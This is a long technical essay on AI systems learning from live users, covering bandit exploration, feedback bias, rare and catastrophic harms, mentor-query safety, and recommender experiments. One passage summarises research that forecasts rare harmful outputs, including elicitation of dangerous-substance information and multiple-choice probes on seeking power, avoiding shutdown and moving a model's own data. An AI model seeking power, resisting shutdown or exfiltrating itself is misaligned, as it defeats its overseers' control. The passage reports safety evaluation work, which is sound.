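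When feedback is biased, the developer needs a measurement that does not share the bias, but the sample can be small. In the flattery example, 100 unbiased comparisons have the same expected squared error as an unlimited number of biased ones, because 0.5²/100 equals 0.05². A developer could also use a small unbiased sample to estimate the bias and correct the large one, but the size of the small sample would limit the accuracy of the result. OpenAI has moved in this direction by adding tests for sycophancy, giving more weight to expert testers' judgement, and committing to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

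## Differences between users

Differences between users both support and weaken the argument from scale. They can supply the varied data that a system would otherwise have to create by exploring, but they also limit how much the system can learn about one person from another's results.

### When variety among users replaces exploration

In a contextual bandit, the system sees some features of each user before it chooses an option. The linear version predicts an option's reward as a weighted sum of those features, with separate weights for each option. A greedy system estimates each option's weights by regression on data from the users who received that option, then gives every new user the option with the highest predicted reward.

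Suppose the coding assistant can offer short or long suggestions and sees one feature of each programmer, x, which runs from −1 for those who write very short functions to 1 for those who write very long ones. The reward is ax for a short suggestion and bx for a long one. Whatever the current estimates of a and b, the greedy system gives one option to everyone with a positive x and the other to everyone with a negative x. Half the users therefore supply data on each option, so the system explores both without ever departing from its default action. If it has assigned the options the wrong way round, the regression soon corrects the mistake.

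Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, call the condition behind this "covariate diversity". If X is the list of a random user's features, it requires that for every direction u

λ_min( E[ XXᵀ · 1{Xᵀu ≥ 0} ] ) ≥ λ₀ > 0

The condition requires users on either side of any flat boundary through zero to vary in every feature and every combination of features. The constant λ₀ is the smallest amount of variation on either side of any such boundary. With two options, each then goes to at least a share λ₀/x_max² of the users, where x_max is the maximum length of X. If x is spread evenly from −1 to 1, λ₀ is 1/6, so each option is guaranteed to go to at least one user in six, though the true share is one in two.

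Bastani and colleagues prove that under this condition, and if few users are close to indifferent between the two options, a greedy system's regret grows only as log T, the slowest rate any algorithm can achieve. They also cite a comparison on 524 public datasets in which greedy choice had lower regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400.

### When the new option never looks best

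The condition fails if an option can be better or worse for all users at once. In the regression, this means adding a constant term to each option's reward.

Suppose programmers accept the usual suggestion 30% of the time. The system estimates that they would accept a new one (20 + 5x)% of the time, where x varies between users, but the true rate is (35 + 5x)%. The highest estimate for any user is 25%, so even with a hundred million varied users, the system never shows the new suggestion again and never corrects its estimate. Practically every user would be better off with the new suggestion.

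If users differed more in their response, the system would try the option with some of them and correct its estimate. With an estimate of 20% + 15x, the prediction exceeds 30% for the one-sixth of users whose x is above two-thirds. If the true rate is 35% + 15x, those users accept about 47.5% of the time instead of the predicted 32.5%, and the estimate rises. Natural variety can therefore replace exploration only when it is large enough to overcome the system's mistake for at least some users. Users must also differ in how they respond to one option compared with another, because a programmer who accepts more of everything does not change which option looks best.

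Another line of theory needs less variety among users because it assumes that options have more in common. *Greedy Algorithm Almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2020) describes each option by its own features, which may change from user to user, but uses one set of weights for all options. A trial of one option therefore gives information about the others, and the same option may be best for every user. The features also vary slightly at random each time. This approach is called smoothed analysis because the random variation smooths away the rare, finely balanced cases in which an algorithm does badly.

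Under these conditions, a greedy system that updates in batches comes close to the lowest regret possible on the same problem, averaged over the possible weights. The proof shows that the greedy system's data could be used to simulate another algorithm's run. For example, if an option's features lie halfway between those of two options users have already received, the average of those two results has the same expected value as the new option's result. After t interactions, the greedy system has at least as much information as the other algorithm would have after t/Y, for some slowdown factor Y. In *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation*, an earlier version of this work, the proof requires Y to grow as 1/ρ², ignoring logarithms, where ρ is the size of the random variation. Halving ρ therefore quadruples Y, as with deliberate perturbations.

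Neither result shows whether the users of a given service are varied enough, and both rely on a linear model of each option's value. A language model's options are whole pieces of text, and nobody has shown that a linear model describes their value.

### Greedy-First

A developer can let the data decide. The Greedy-First method of Bastani and colleagues works as follows:

1. Use greedy choice for a fixed number of users, t₀.
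2. After each further user, measure how much information the system has about each option in the direction it knows least about. (Technically, this is the smallest eigenvalue of the sum of XXᵀ over the users who received the option.)
3. If this figure falls below λ₀t/4 for any option, where t is the number of users so far, switch permanently to a standard algorithm that explores.

With a single feature, the measure in step 2 is the sum of x² over the users who received the option. In the example of short and long suggestions, λ₀ is 1/6, so the threshold after 1,200 users is 50. An option that went to half of them would have a sum of about 200, while an option that nobody received would have a sum of zero, which would trigger the switch. A developer who does not know λ₀ can estimate it from the first t₀ users.

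Greedy-First, which starts with greedy choices and switches to exploration if needed, keeps regret growing as log T whether or not users are diverse. Bastani and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of 10,000 decisions each, with two options and three features. With diverse users, Greedy-First never switched to exploration. When they added a constant term, it switched in 69 runs in one setting and 139 in another. In those settings, pure greedy choice did very badly on average because it failed in a minority of runs and kept losing reward in them. Greedy-First had lower regret than any of the algorithms that explored from the start.

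Bastani and colleagues also tested the methods on records of patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose correct dose varies widely. The high dose is right for very few patients. The greedy system never gave it to anyone, so every patient who needed it got the wrong dose, yet the system had the lowest average regret of all the methods over the length of the dataset. Greedy-First began to explore because it had too little data on the high dose, and it did worse. Bastani and colleagues expect that with more patients, the exploring methods would eventually outperform the greedy one. They add that the greedy system would do poorly if mistakes harmed high-dose patients more than others.

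### Detecting that groups differ

To avoid such mistakes, a system must find out which groups need something different. If users fall into G equal groups, an effect estimated within one group has a standard error √G times as large as one estimated from all users. With a million users and an acceptance rate of 30%, an experiment that gives half of them a new version can detect an average effect as small as about 0.26 percentage points. If those users are split into 100 groups, the smallest effect it can detect within each group is about 2.6 points.

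Showing that two groups respond differently is even harder. If N users are split into two equal groups and half of each group gets the new version, the estimated average effect has variance 4σ²/N. The estimated effect within one group has variance 8σ²/N, because that group has half the users. The variances of the two groups' estimates add, so the difference between the estimates has variance 16σ²/N and a standard error twice that of the average effect.

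Statisticians call this difference an interaction. If the interaction is half the size of the average effect, its ratio to its own standard error is a quarter of the corresponding ratio for the average effect. Precision grows with the square root of the number of users, so detecting the interaction equally reliably takes 4² = 16 times as many. When one group makes up only a share π of the users, the variance becomes 4σ²/(Nπ(1 − π)), and the number of users rises further. At a 30% acceptance rate, the requirements are:

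| Effect to detect | Users needed |
|---|---|
| Average gain of 2 points | 17,000 |
| Gains of 2.5 and 1.5 points in two equal groups | 270,000 |
| The same 1-point difference, with one group 5% of users | 1.4 million |

A large service can easily reach these numbers. Many differences between groups also don't change which version is better. If one group gains 2.5 points and the other 1.5, both should get the new version, whether or not the developer knows that they differ. The danger is a new version that helps one group and harms the other, but such reversals are easier to detect because they are large compared with the average effect. When the two groups are the same size, detecting a reversal never takes more users than detecting the average effect. If the new version produces a 2-point gain for 95% of users and a 2-point loss for the other 5%, detecting the difference between the groups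 takes only about four times as many users as detecting the average gain.

Scale helps much less when nobody knows which groups to compare. Twenty yes-or-no characteristics divide users into just over a million combinations. A day's 400 million requests would supply about 380 for each combination, enough to detect an effect of 13 points. A developer who searches through all the combinations will also find many differences due to chance. If a difference depends on something the system does not record, such as whether the programmer is colour-blind, no amount of data will separate the groups.

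### Borrowing from other users

Between treating all users as one and treating each as a separate problem lies partial pooling, which combines a user's own results with everybody else's. Let B be the variance between users, which measures how much their true acceptance rates differ, and W the variance within users, which measures how much a single user's results vary from one suggestion to the next. After n results from one user, the best weighted average is

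estimate = w × (user's own average) + (1 − w) × (average of all users), where w = n / (n + W/B)

Suppose the average acceptance rate is 30% and users' true rates vary around it with a standard deviation of 10 points. Then the variance between users, B, is 0.01, the average variance of a single user's results, W, is about 0.20, and W/B is 20. Everyone else's data together count for as much as 20 of the user's own results. If a user has accepted 10 of 20 suggestions, their estimated rate is 40%, halfway between their own 50% and the overall average of 30%. After 180 results, the user's own average gets 90% of the weight.

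For a new user there is nothing but other people's data. If J earlier users have given n results each, the variance of the prediction error is

B + B/J + W/(nJ)

With 20 results from each of 100 earlier users, the typical error is 10.1 points. With a million earlier users, it is 10.0. Adding users shrinks the last two terms but not the first, so beyond the first hundred, more users barely improve a plain average as a prediction for a new user. Twenty results from the new user would reduce the typical error to about 7.1 points, and 180 would reduce it to 3.2.

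A larger population can still help by revealing what predicts the differences. If experience and programming language explained three-quarters of B, the typical error for a new user would fall from 10 points to 5. Finding such patterns takes a lot of data, and may be the most valuable use of millions of users. But some of B remains after the system has used every feature it can observe, and only the individual's own results can reduce that part.

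Differences between users affect how cautious a system can be. An assistant can learn what people have in common by exploring with other users, but to learn how one programmer responds to an unfamiliar kind of suggestion, it has to try that kind of suggestion with that programmer. Twenty trials take 2,000 interactions at an exploration rate of 1% and 200,000 at 0.01%, which is more than most people will ever have.

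*Diversity and Exploration in Social Learning* (Immorlica, Mao and Tzamos, 2019) models people who inspect items, such as colleges or restaurants, at a small cost after learning what earlier people found. An item's value to a person is the sum of a quality that is the same for everybody and a personal score. The variances of these two parts add up to 1, so only the mix changes. When everybody has the same taste, the average payoff stays below a fixed limit however many people take part, because once somebody finds a good enough item, nobody inspects another. When tastes have nothing in common, nobody can learn from anyone else. Average payoffs are higher between these extremes, where people differ enough to try new things and agree enough for the results to be useful to others. In very short or very long runs, though, societies with less variety do better.

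### How a majority can worsen a minority's results

A small group does not always gain from sharing a system with a large one, even though sharing gives the system more data. *The Externalities of Exploration* gives an example in which a navigation service sends drivers to the same destination over one of two bridges with unknown travel times. The majority, 95% of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. Of the remaining 5%, one in twenty can use either bridge, and the rest can reach only the bottom one.

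A UCB method favours the option it has less data on. When it serves everybody, it has plenty of data on the top bridge, so it tends to send the minority of drivers who have a choice over the bottom one. When it serves the minority alone, it has more data on the bottom bridge and tends to send them over the top. If the top bridge is faster, the majority's presence makes the minority worse off, and the minority's total regret grows as √T, compared with a constant when the method serves them alone. If the bottom bridge is faster, the figures are reversed and the majority's presence helps. No algorithm can match the better of the two outcomes in both cases.

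The harm comes from where the majority's data happen to fall, not from different preferences, since all the drivers agree on which bridge is better. The result shows that more data can make some users worse off, but the loss it shows is small in absolute terms. The proof sets the difference between the bridges at 1/√T on a reward scale from 0 to 1, where T is the number of trips, so for a million trips the difference is 0.001. About 2,500 of those trips involve a choice, so sending every one over the wrong bridge would lose 2.5 units of reward in total.

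The harm nearly disappears when the data are diverse. If the features vary randomly and the algorithm chooses greedily in batches, the minority's regret is at most Y times what it would be under any other algorithm, whether or not the majority is present, plus an amount that hardly grows with T. Y is the slowdown factor from the simulation argument. The bridge example lacks this variation because each trip crosses one bridge or the other.

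The burden of exploration can also fall unevenly. In the example, all of it falls on the one driver in 400 who has a choice. A system that minimises total regret tends to do this, because it explores wherever exploring adds the least regret. Suppose it needs 1,000 trials of a doubtful option, and each trial means a loss of 0.02 for a member of one group or 0.03 for a member of another. Running every trial in the first group gives a total loss of 20. Dividing them 600 to 400 makes each group lose 12, for a total of 24, which is 20% more. If each group has a million members, the average loss per person is tiny either way. The unfairness becomes serious if the same group is repeatedly chosen because it loses least from each test, or if results from that group do not carry over to the people who benefit from them.

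### One lesson for millions of users

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) argues that pooling is so far the only kind of learning from deployment that works. He writes that the successful systems "have had to learn the same thing across millions of users". Cursor's suggestion system, for example, trains on the same objective for every request. Patel argues that pooling is needed because updating a model's weights requires far more examples than a person would need, so a session that may teach a human colleague a great deal is not enough to train a better model. Models do learn quickly from the text in their context, but that learning is lost unless something transfers it to the weights. Patel expects new methods to change this by the end of 2027.

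*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) partly supports him. It describes a method for improving code completion using the edits of developers at Tencent Cloud. For each request, the method records the code just before and after the cursor, follows the file as the developer works, and takes the code that ends up between those two pieces. A second language model trims this to what the developer needed at the time of the request, and the assistant trains on the result. The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The improvement carried over to users outside the company and grew with the amount of data. One organisation's developers were therefore enough, without millions of public users, but they all taught the model the same thing. The benefit to outside users suggests that the model learned mostly general skill rather than how one company works.

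Learning from one person is a harder test. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) gave small language models one simulated user each and trained them every night on that day's work, in 127 runs of up to a year. In most experiments, the model handled 30 shopping requests a day in an artificial online shop. A judge decided which attempts were good enough to train on, and the training adjusted a small set of added weights. When the judge knew the true outcomes, the average score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there.

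Very few examples could be enough. In one experiment, a separate model judged each attempt from the user's reaction and accepted at most seven lessons in two weeks, yet four of the five models reached scores between 34 and 59. The lesson was simply to complete a purchase, which any other user could have taught them, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict Patel's claim about the number of examples. Before training, the models completed a purchase in only 19% of test tasks and usually ran out of steps in the rest. After training guided by true outcomes, they completed one 99% of the time, but their purchases matched the requests no better than before.

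Learning from one person was also fragile. When the simulated users behaved more realistically, some thanked the assistant warmly after a failure and left. The judge counted this as a success, and three of five models collapsed after learning from one to three such failures on the first night. Kongsilp then built a judge that first checks whether the user has given a clear verdict. Four of five models stayed close to the best possible score for two weeks while learning from about two lessons a day, but by day 60 their scores had fallen to between 9 and 22. Their lessons had remained almost free of failures, and the cause of the decline is unknown.

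The trouble was worse in a customer-service test, where customers could not see whether the assistant had done what they asked. About 80% of the accepted lessons came from failed tasks for which customers had sincerely thanked the assistant. The larger of the two models tested went from completing 23% of tasks to completing 4%. When it learned from true outcomes instead, its completion rate still fell, to 13%. Three-quarters of its correct lessons came from airline tasks, where it improved, while its results in retail and telecoms got worse.

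The experiments used small models and simulated users, not products, so they don't refute Patel's claim about systems already in use. But they suggest that the number of examples isn't the only obstacle. A single wrong lesson can ruin a model that has only a few, while an accidental error hardly matters in a pool of millions. Pooling doesn't protect against a bias that users share, such as politeness.

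### People who give feedback are not a random sample

Even honest and well-informed feedback can mislead if some users are more likely to give it than others. Suppose 70% of a million users are satisfied with an assistant. One in 100 satisfied users leaves a rating, but three in 100 dissatisfied ones do. The developer receives 7,000 good ratings and 9,000 bad ones, and concludes that 44% are satisfied. This estimate is 26 points too low, even though its standard error is only 0.4 points.

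A comparison between versions is reliable only if both attract ratings from the same kinds of people. A new version might satisfy 68% of users instead of 70%, but have a cheerful tone that raises the share of satisfied users who leave ratings from 1% to 1.5%. If 3% of dissatisfied users rate each version, the share of ratings that are positive rises from 44% to 52%, and the worse version looks clearly better. Random assignment does not prevent this, because the version itself changes who responds.

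Feedback is usually missing. When Kongsilp had a larger model label reactions from one collection of real chats, it labeled about half of them unclear. The careful judge ignored unclear reactions, so the surviving shopping models learned from only 10 to 13% of their own successes. A system trained this way learns mostly from people who state their opinions plainly and from tasks that lead them to do so.

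Echo avoids part of the problem by using the code that developers leave in their files, which requires no rating. But it gets no data from people who have switched the assistant off, whom the assistant may have served worst. Weighting the answers to match known characteristics, such as experience or country, helps only if the people who respond resemble those in the same category who don't. A direct survey can be more accurate with far fewer people. If 1,000 users chosen at random all answered, the standard error of estimated satisfaction would be about 1.4 points, compared with the 26-point error from 16,000 volunteers.

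## Rare, severe and irreversible harms

User feedback mostly concerns everyday results, such as whether a suggestion was useful. Some harms are so rare that almost no user will ever experience one, yet a large service can cause them every day. If one interaction in ten million does serious harm, a service with a billion interactions a day causes about 100 such harms daily.

A rare, severe harm can have little effect on an average. Suppose the coding assistant gains 0.75 for an accepted suggestion and loses 10,000 for deleting a customer's data. If it deletes data once in ten million interactions, the expected loss per interaction is 0.001. That is less than the expected loss of 0.0015 from bad suggestions at a 1% exploration rate, so both would be negligible under the argument from scale. But the loss of the data falls entirely on one customer instead of being spread across many programmers,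 as the loss from bad suggestions is.

### The rule of three

Nobody knows how often an untried option does harm. If its harm rate is p, the chance that N independent trials cause no harm is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−Np) when p is small. That chance is 5% when Np is about 3. So if 3/p trials cause no harm, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, a result known as the rule of three.

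Showing that one exploratory option has a harm rate below one in ten million therefore takes 30 million trials, or 30 days at a million a day. At the 400,000 exploratory trials a day in the earlier example, testing one option takes 75 days and testing 100 takes more than 20 years, although one day of those trials is enough to detect 3-point gaps in acceptance.

Thirty million trials are enough only if none of them causes harm. If one does, the developer needs about 47 million trials in total for the same assurance. An option that meets the limit can still fail the test. If its true rate of harm is half the limit, 30 million trials will all be harmless only about 22% of the time.

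Each change to the system also weakens the old evidence, because earlier results apply only as far as the new version behaves like the old one. Cursor's suggestion system handles roughly 30 million requests in the time it takes to train a new version. Even if every request tested the same behaviour, a version would only just qualify before the next one replaced it. Since one fault can affect every copy at once, a month without harm provides little evidence about conditions that did not arise that month.

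### Measuring a change in a rare harm

A developer may also want to know whether a new version makes a known harm more or less common. The earlier formula for comparing two options was 16σ²/Δ² trials per option. For a rare yes-or-no event with rate p, the variance σ² is p(1 − p), which is practically p. If the new version changes the rate by a fraction r, the gap Δ is rp. Substituting these gives

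trials per group = 16p / (rp)² = 16 / (pr²)

Detecting a 10% change in the rate of a harm that occurs once in a million trials takes 1.6 billion trials per group. A service with 400 million daily requests could do this in eight days by giving the new version to half its users. If it gave the new version to only 1% of users, it would need about 200 days, even though data from the other 99% would establish the old rate almost exactly. Detecting a doubling of the rate takes far fewer trials, about 24 million per group.

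Multiplying the formula by p gives the number of cases in each group, about 16/r². Detecting a 10% change therefore takes about 1,600 cases per group, however rare the harm is. Most of these cases would have happened under the old version too, but if the new version is 10% worse, the test adds about 160. A larger service can complete the test sooner, but the number of people harmed stays the same.

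### Evidence from driverless cars

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how many miles of test driving could show that driverless cars are safe. Their benchmark was the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Using the exact formula behind the rule of three, they found that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

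Estimating a death rate at that level to within 20% would take far longer, because it would require about 96 deaths and therefore 8.8 billion miles. Showing that the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, would take 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

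A decade later, driving at scale has supplied part of the missing evidence. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, up from just over 220 million through March (Waymo, 2026). Compared with human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, Waymo's cars had 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. The published figures imply about three such crashes, compared with 58 expected from the human benchmark.

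Waymo could show this with far fewer miles than RAND's billions because it measured a more common outcome and a larger difference. Serious crashes in Waymo's benchmark are about 20 times as frequent per mile as deaths in RAND's, and a 95% reduction is much easier to detect than a 20% one. Waymo's data combine deaths with serious injuries, so they do not show how the cars compare on deaths alone. At Waymo's reported pace of just over 4 million miles a week, driving RAND's 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years, or about five years with a fleet ten times as large.

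Waymo produced the comparison itself, though it used crash reports that US regulators require and methods from peer-reviewed papers. The human benchmark excludes freeways and does not adjust for the time of day. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) say the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance.

This kind of evidence arrives only after deployment, so Waymo treats it as a retrospective check and uses other methods to decide whether a version is safe enough to release. The mileage also reflects the fleet's usual driving, and it would be much harder to show that a rare manoeuvre is safe. If the cars tried some unusual manoeuvre once every 10,000 miles, 271 million miles would include about 27,000 trials. Even if none of them caused harm, that would show only that the manoeuvre causes harm less than about once in 9,000 attempts.

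### Near misses, simulation and testing without acting

A developer can learn faster by counting near misses. If a serious accident happens once in a million trials and there are 1,000 near misses for each accident, near misses happen once in a thousand trials. Detecting a 10% change in the near-miss rate takes 1.6 million trials per group, instead of the 1.6 billion needed to detect the same change in the accident rate.

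Using near misses to track accidents works only if the ratio between the two stays about the same. Suppose a new version halves the number of near misses but makes each one three times as likely to end in an accident. Judged by near misses, the new version would look 50% better, but accidents would have risen by 50%.

Waymo's figures show that the ratio of mild to severe events can change. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries of any severity. If serious crashes had fallen by the same proportion, there would have been about ten instead of three. Estimating the improvement from milder crashes would have understated it here, but could overstate it for another system.

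Kalra and Paddock recommend supplementing road tests with simulation, among other methods. Suppose a dangerous situation arises once in a million miles, and a car mishandles it once in a thousand times. That causes one accident per billion miles, so certifying that rate on the road would take three billion miles. A simulator can skip the uneventful miles and present the situation 3,000 times. But the developer has to know that the situation exists and how often it arises, and the simulator has to reproduce what makes it dangerous. Kalra and Paddock expect some uncertainty to remain whatever methods developers use.

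A system can also work out what it would do without doing it. Similarly, when a test driver takes control before a possible failure, engineers can analyse what the car would have done. A coding assistant could generate and check suggestions for 30 million real requests without showing any to a programmer.

Checking suggestions without showing them to users can reveal harms that are visible in the output itself, such as a command that deletes files, but not how people would react to the output. The checking also has to be extremely accurate. At a harm rate of one in ten million, 30 million suggestions include about three harmful ones. A checker that wrongly flags one harmless suggestion in a thousand would produce about 30,000 false alarms, making those three very hard to find.

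### Forecasting rare outputs from small tests

Extreme-value statistics, which deals with the largest values in a sample, offers a way to predict rare behaviour without generating millions of outputs. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) apply it to language models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. A model can answer the same query differently each time, so every query has what they call an elicitation probability, the chance that an answer shows a particular behaviour. A standard test collects one answer per query and counts failures. By estimating these probabilities, Jones and colleagues also measure how close the model came to failing.

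Their method has three steps:

1. For each test query, estimate the elicitation probability p and convert it into a score, −ln(−ln p).
2. Fit a straight line to the ten highest scores, which relates the score to the logarithm of the number of queries it takes to find one that high.
3. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in deployment.

Jones and colleagues get the straight line by assuming that the highest values in a large sample follow a Gumbel distribution, one of three patterns that extreme-value theory allows. Under this pattern, −ln p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

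Suppose the worst of 100 queries elicits a harmful answer once in a million attempts, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10,000. If p is the probability of a harmful answer to the worst query, −ln p has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third again with each further tenfold increase in queries, the worst of 10,000 will elicit a harmful answer about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. A test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would probably have found no harmful answers.

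Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. The method's average error was a factor of about 50, though 72% of its forecasts were within a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250. Underestimates are important because they give false reassurance. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

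One forecasting method estimates the chance that a model will give at least one harmful answer when it answers each query once. This chance can be high even if every query is unlikely to produce a harmful answer. For example, if 500,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing one, the chance of at least one harmful answer is more than 99%. The method's forecasts were off by a factor of about 20 on average when it used 1,000 test queries to forecast deployments of up to 500,000 queries.

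Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific answer or keyword, which takes little computation. In a smaller experiment closer to real use, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers per query and looked for useful instructions in any wording. The forecasts were right three-quarters of the time about whether the worst query would succeed in more than half its attempts. In another experiment, which involved no attempt at misuse, the researchers varied the standing instructions that a developer gives a model and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and moving its own data elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

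Forecasts that can be wrong by a factor of 20 or 50 are too inaccurate to be used to certify a rate below one in ten million. They are more useful as warnings, since they can identify a behaviour before release that would otherwise first appear in use. Jones and colleagues checked them only for deployments up to 1,000 times as large as the test. They think the method would extend to billions of queries, but going from a thousand queries to a billion is a millionfold increase. They also assumed that deployment brings the same kinds of query as the test, but real attackers adapt and users find new uses. A forecast also covers only behaviours that the developer has chosen to look for, so it cannot reveal an unforeseen kind of harm.

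### When everyone shares the catastrophe

The harms discussed so far each affect one person or a small group, and the service can learn from the case, compensate the victim where possible and carry on. The tradeoff between exploration and caution is different for a catastrophe that affects everyone, such as the permanent destruction of all customers' data.

Suppose each exploratory trial has probability q of causing such a catastrophe. The chance of escaping it over N trials is

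(1 − q)^N ≈ e^(−Nq)

Suppose each exploratory trial has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing harm. If the harm is local, a billion trials would harm one person on average, and each trial would endanger only the person who received it. If the harm is a shared catastrophe, a billion trials would have a 63% chance of causing it. Even a user who always receives the default action would face that full risk, so spreading exploration across users would no longer keep each user's risk close to zero.

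Lowering the exploration rate as the service grows does not reduce the risk of disaster if the number of exploratory trials stays the same. A service that runs 400,000 such trials a day, with q at one in a billion, has about a 14% chance of disaster each year, whether the trials come from 400 million daily requests or 40 billion.

Trials also cannot safely establish that q is low enough. To keep the risk over a billion trials below 1%, q must be below one in 100 billion. Confirming this with the rule of three would take 300 billion trials without a catastrophe. If the true rate were exactly at the limit, there would be a 95% chance of at least one catastrophe during those trials. A budget for lost reward doesn't protect against this either, because later success with the default action cannot restore what everyone has lost.

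### Small losses that add up to ruin

Ruin can also come from many small losses. In *The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022), a learner starts with a budget, and each result, between −1 and 1, is added to it. If the budget runs out, the process stops for good. One of the paper's examples is a medical trial that stops when patients' overall results fall below a limit set by an ethics committee.

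Suppose every decision gains 1, loses 1 or changes nothing. If an option gains more often than it loses, the chance that a learner who always uses it will eventually be ruined is

(chance of a loss / chance of a gain)^B

Option A gains one unit 60% of the time and loses one 30% of the time, while option B gains one 30% of the time and loses one 10% of the time. Option A gains more on average, 0.3 units per decision versus 0.2. But with a budget of 3 units, the risk of ruin is 12.5% with option A and 3.7% with option B.

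Early exploration is dangerous when the budget is small. Two losing experiments would reduce the budget from 3 to 1 and raise the risk of ruin with option B to 33%. With a starting budget of 20, two losses would leave that risk below one in 100 million.

Riou and colleagues prove that when ruin is possible, every strategy has some set of options on which another strategy earns more, by an amount proportional to the number of decisions. This happens because early ruin forfeits all later rewards. They therefore look for a strategy that no other strategy can beat on some sets of options without doing worse on others. Their solution begins with options that appear safe and explores more once the budget has grown.

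This result supports a limited version of the argument from scale. An established service with large reserves of money and public trust can survive experiments that might ruin a new one. But the model caps each loss at 1, so the result does not apply to a single failure that destroys the entire reserve.

### Asking a mentor

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies single failures of this kind. At each step, the system sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the goal is to maximize the product of these probabilities, which is the chance of getting through all T steps without one. The system never observes the probabilities, so a dangerous action that happens to end well looks the same as a safe one.

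The theorem applies to systems whose number of questions to the mentor grows more slowly than the number of steps. In the worst case, as the number of steps grows, the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe exceeds the system's by an amount that approaches 1. The system is then almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so an answer about one section doesn't help the system in another. Suppose a billion steps are spread evenly across ten million sections and the system asks a million questions. In at least nine-tenths of the sections, it asks no questions and can only guess. In one version of the construction, a wrong guess has, on average, a one in 40 million chance of causing a catastrophe. But about 450 million wrong guesses reduce the chance of avoiding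 catastrophe to about one in 77,000.

Plaut and colleagues offer a remedy when the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn (technically, it must belong to a known class of strategies with limited complexity). The system queries the mentor at random times and uses the answers to predict what the mentor would do. Before taking an action, it also queries the mentor if the current situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor chose that action. The proof assumes that an action the mentor chose in one situation is almost as safe as the mentor's own choice in similar ones. The random queries keep wrong predictions rare, and the check for unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each wrong prediction can be. As the number of steps grows, the added risk compared with the mentor and the share of steps that need a query both fall towards zero.

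*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to systems that must also earn rewards. In its "Heaven or Hell" example, one action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, and a system without help cannot tell which is which before it chooses. With a mentor, under similar assumptions, the system's average reward approaches the mentor's even when some errors are permanent.

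Questions therefore become rarer with experience, at a rate that depends on n, the number of features that describe a situation. Leaving out constants, the later paper's limit on the number of questions over T steps is T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For a billion steps, the limit is 5.6 million questions (0.6% of steps) with one feature and 390 million (39%) with ten. A real system might need fewer, since these are worst-case guarantees.

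The guarantees compare the system only with its mentor. A medical system that learns from a careful doctor can become about as safe as that doctor, but this method will not lead it to discover a better treatment that the doctor never uses. The later paper cites Kosoy's result that the system can eventually do as well as possible if the mentor takes only safe actions and has some chance of choosing the best one. In both cases, the mentor supplies knowledge that the system would otherwise have to gain by exploring.

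Handing unfamiliar cases to people is expensive for a large service, but it can greatly reduce harm. If 0.1% of a billion daily interactions each require two minutes of a person's time, the service needs about 4,200 people working eight hours a day. Suppose all serious harms arise in unfamiliar situations, the system recognises 99% of those situations, and the people who take over make no mistakes. The service would then cause one serious harm a day instead of 100. For a shared catastrophe, the same hundredfold reduction in the risk per trial would lower the total risk over a billion trials from 63% to 1%, but the total would still reach 63% after 100 billion trials.

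## What systems that learn from live users have reported

Several companies have published results from systems that learn while people use them. Most of these results compare a new version with an old one, which shows whether the system improved but not whether exploration caused the improvement. Two video platforms have run tests that isolate the effect of exploration.

### Why ordinary tests undervalue exploration

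*Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports live experiments on one of the largest short-video services, which has billions of users. Its recommender picks a few hundred candidates from billions of videos, and a ranking model orders them by predicted appeal. New videos, and older ones that few people have watched, seldom rank high enough to be seen. Without data from viewers, the service keeps ranking them low.

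Platforms normally judge a change with an A/B test, and according to Su and colleagues, A/B tests of exploration often show no effect on engagement, or a loss. People in the exploring group see videos whose appeal the system can predict less reliably, so on average they enjoy them a little less. But when they help a good new video reach people who like it, that video becomes available to the control group too. The two groups' ranking models also usually train on the same data, so any improvement in predictions reaches both groups.

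If exploration harms each exploring user by c and benefits every user by b, the exploring group gains b − c and the control group gains b. The measured difference is −c, however large b is.

The size of the test adds to the problem, because an exploring group usually makes up only 1 to 5% of traffic, too little to change what the ranking model learns. If 5% of users explore the whole catalogue, each video also gets only a twentieth of the exploratory views it would get after a full launch.

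### Splitting the videos as well as the viewers

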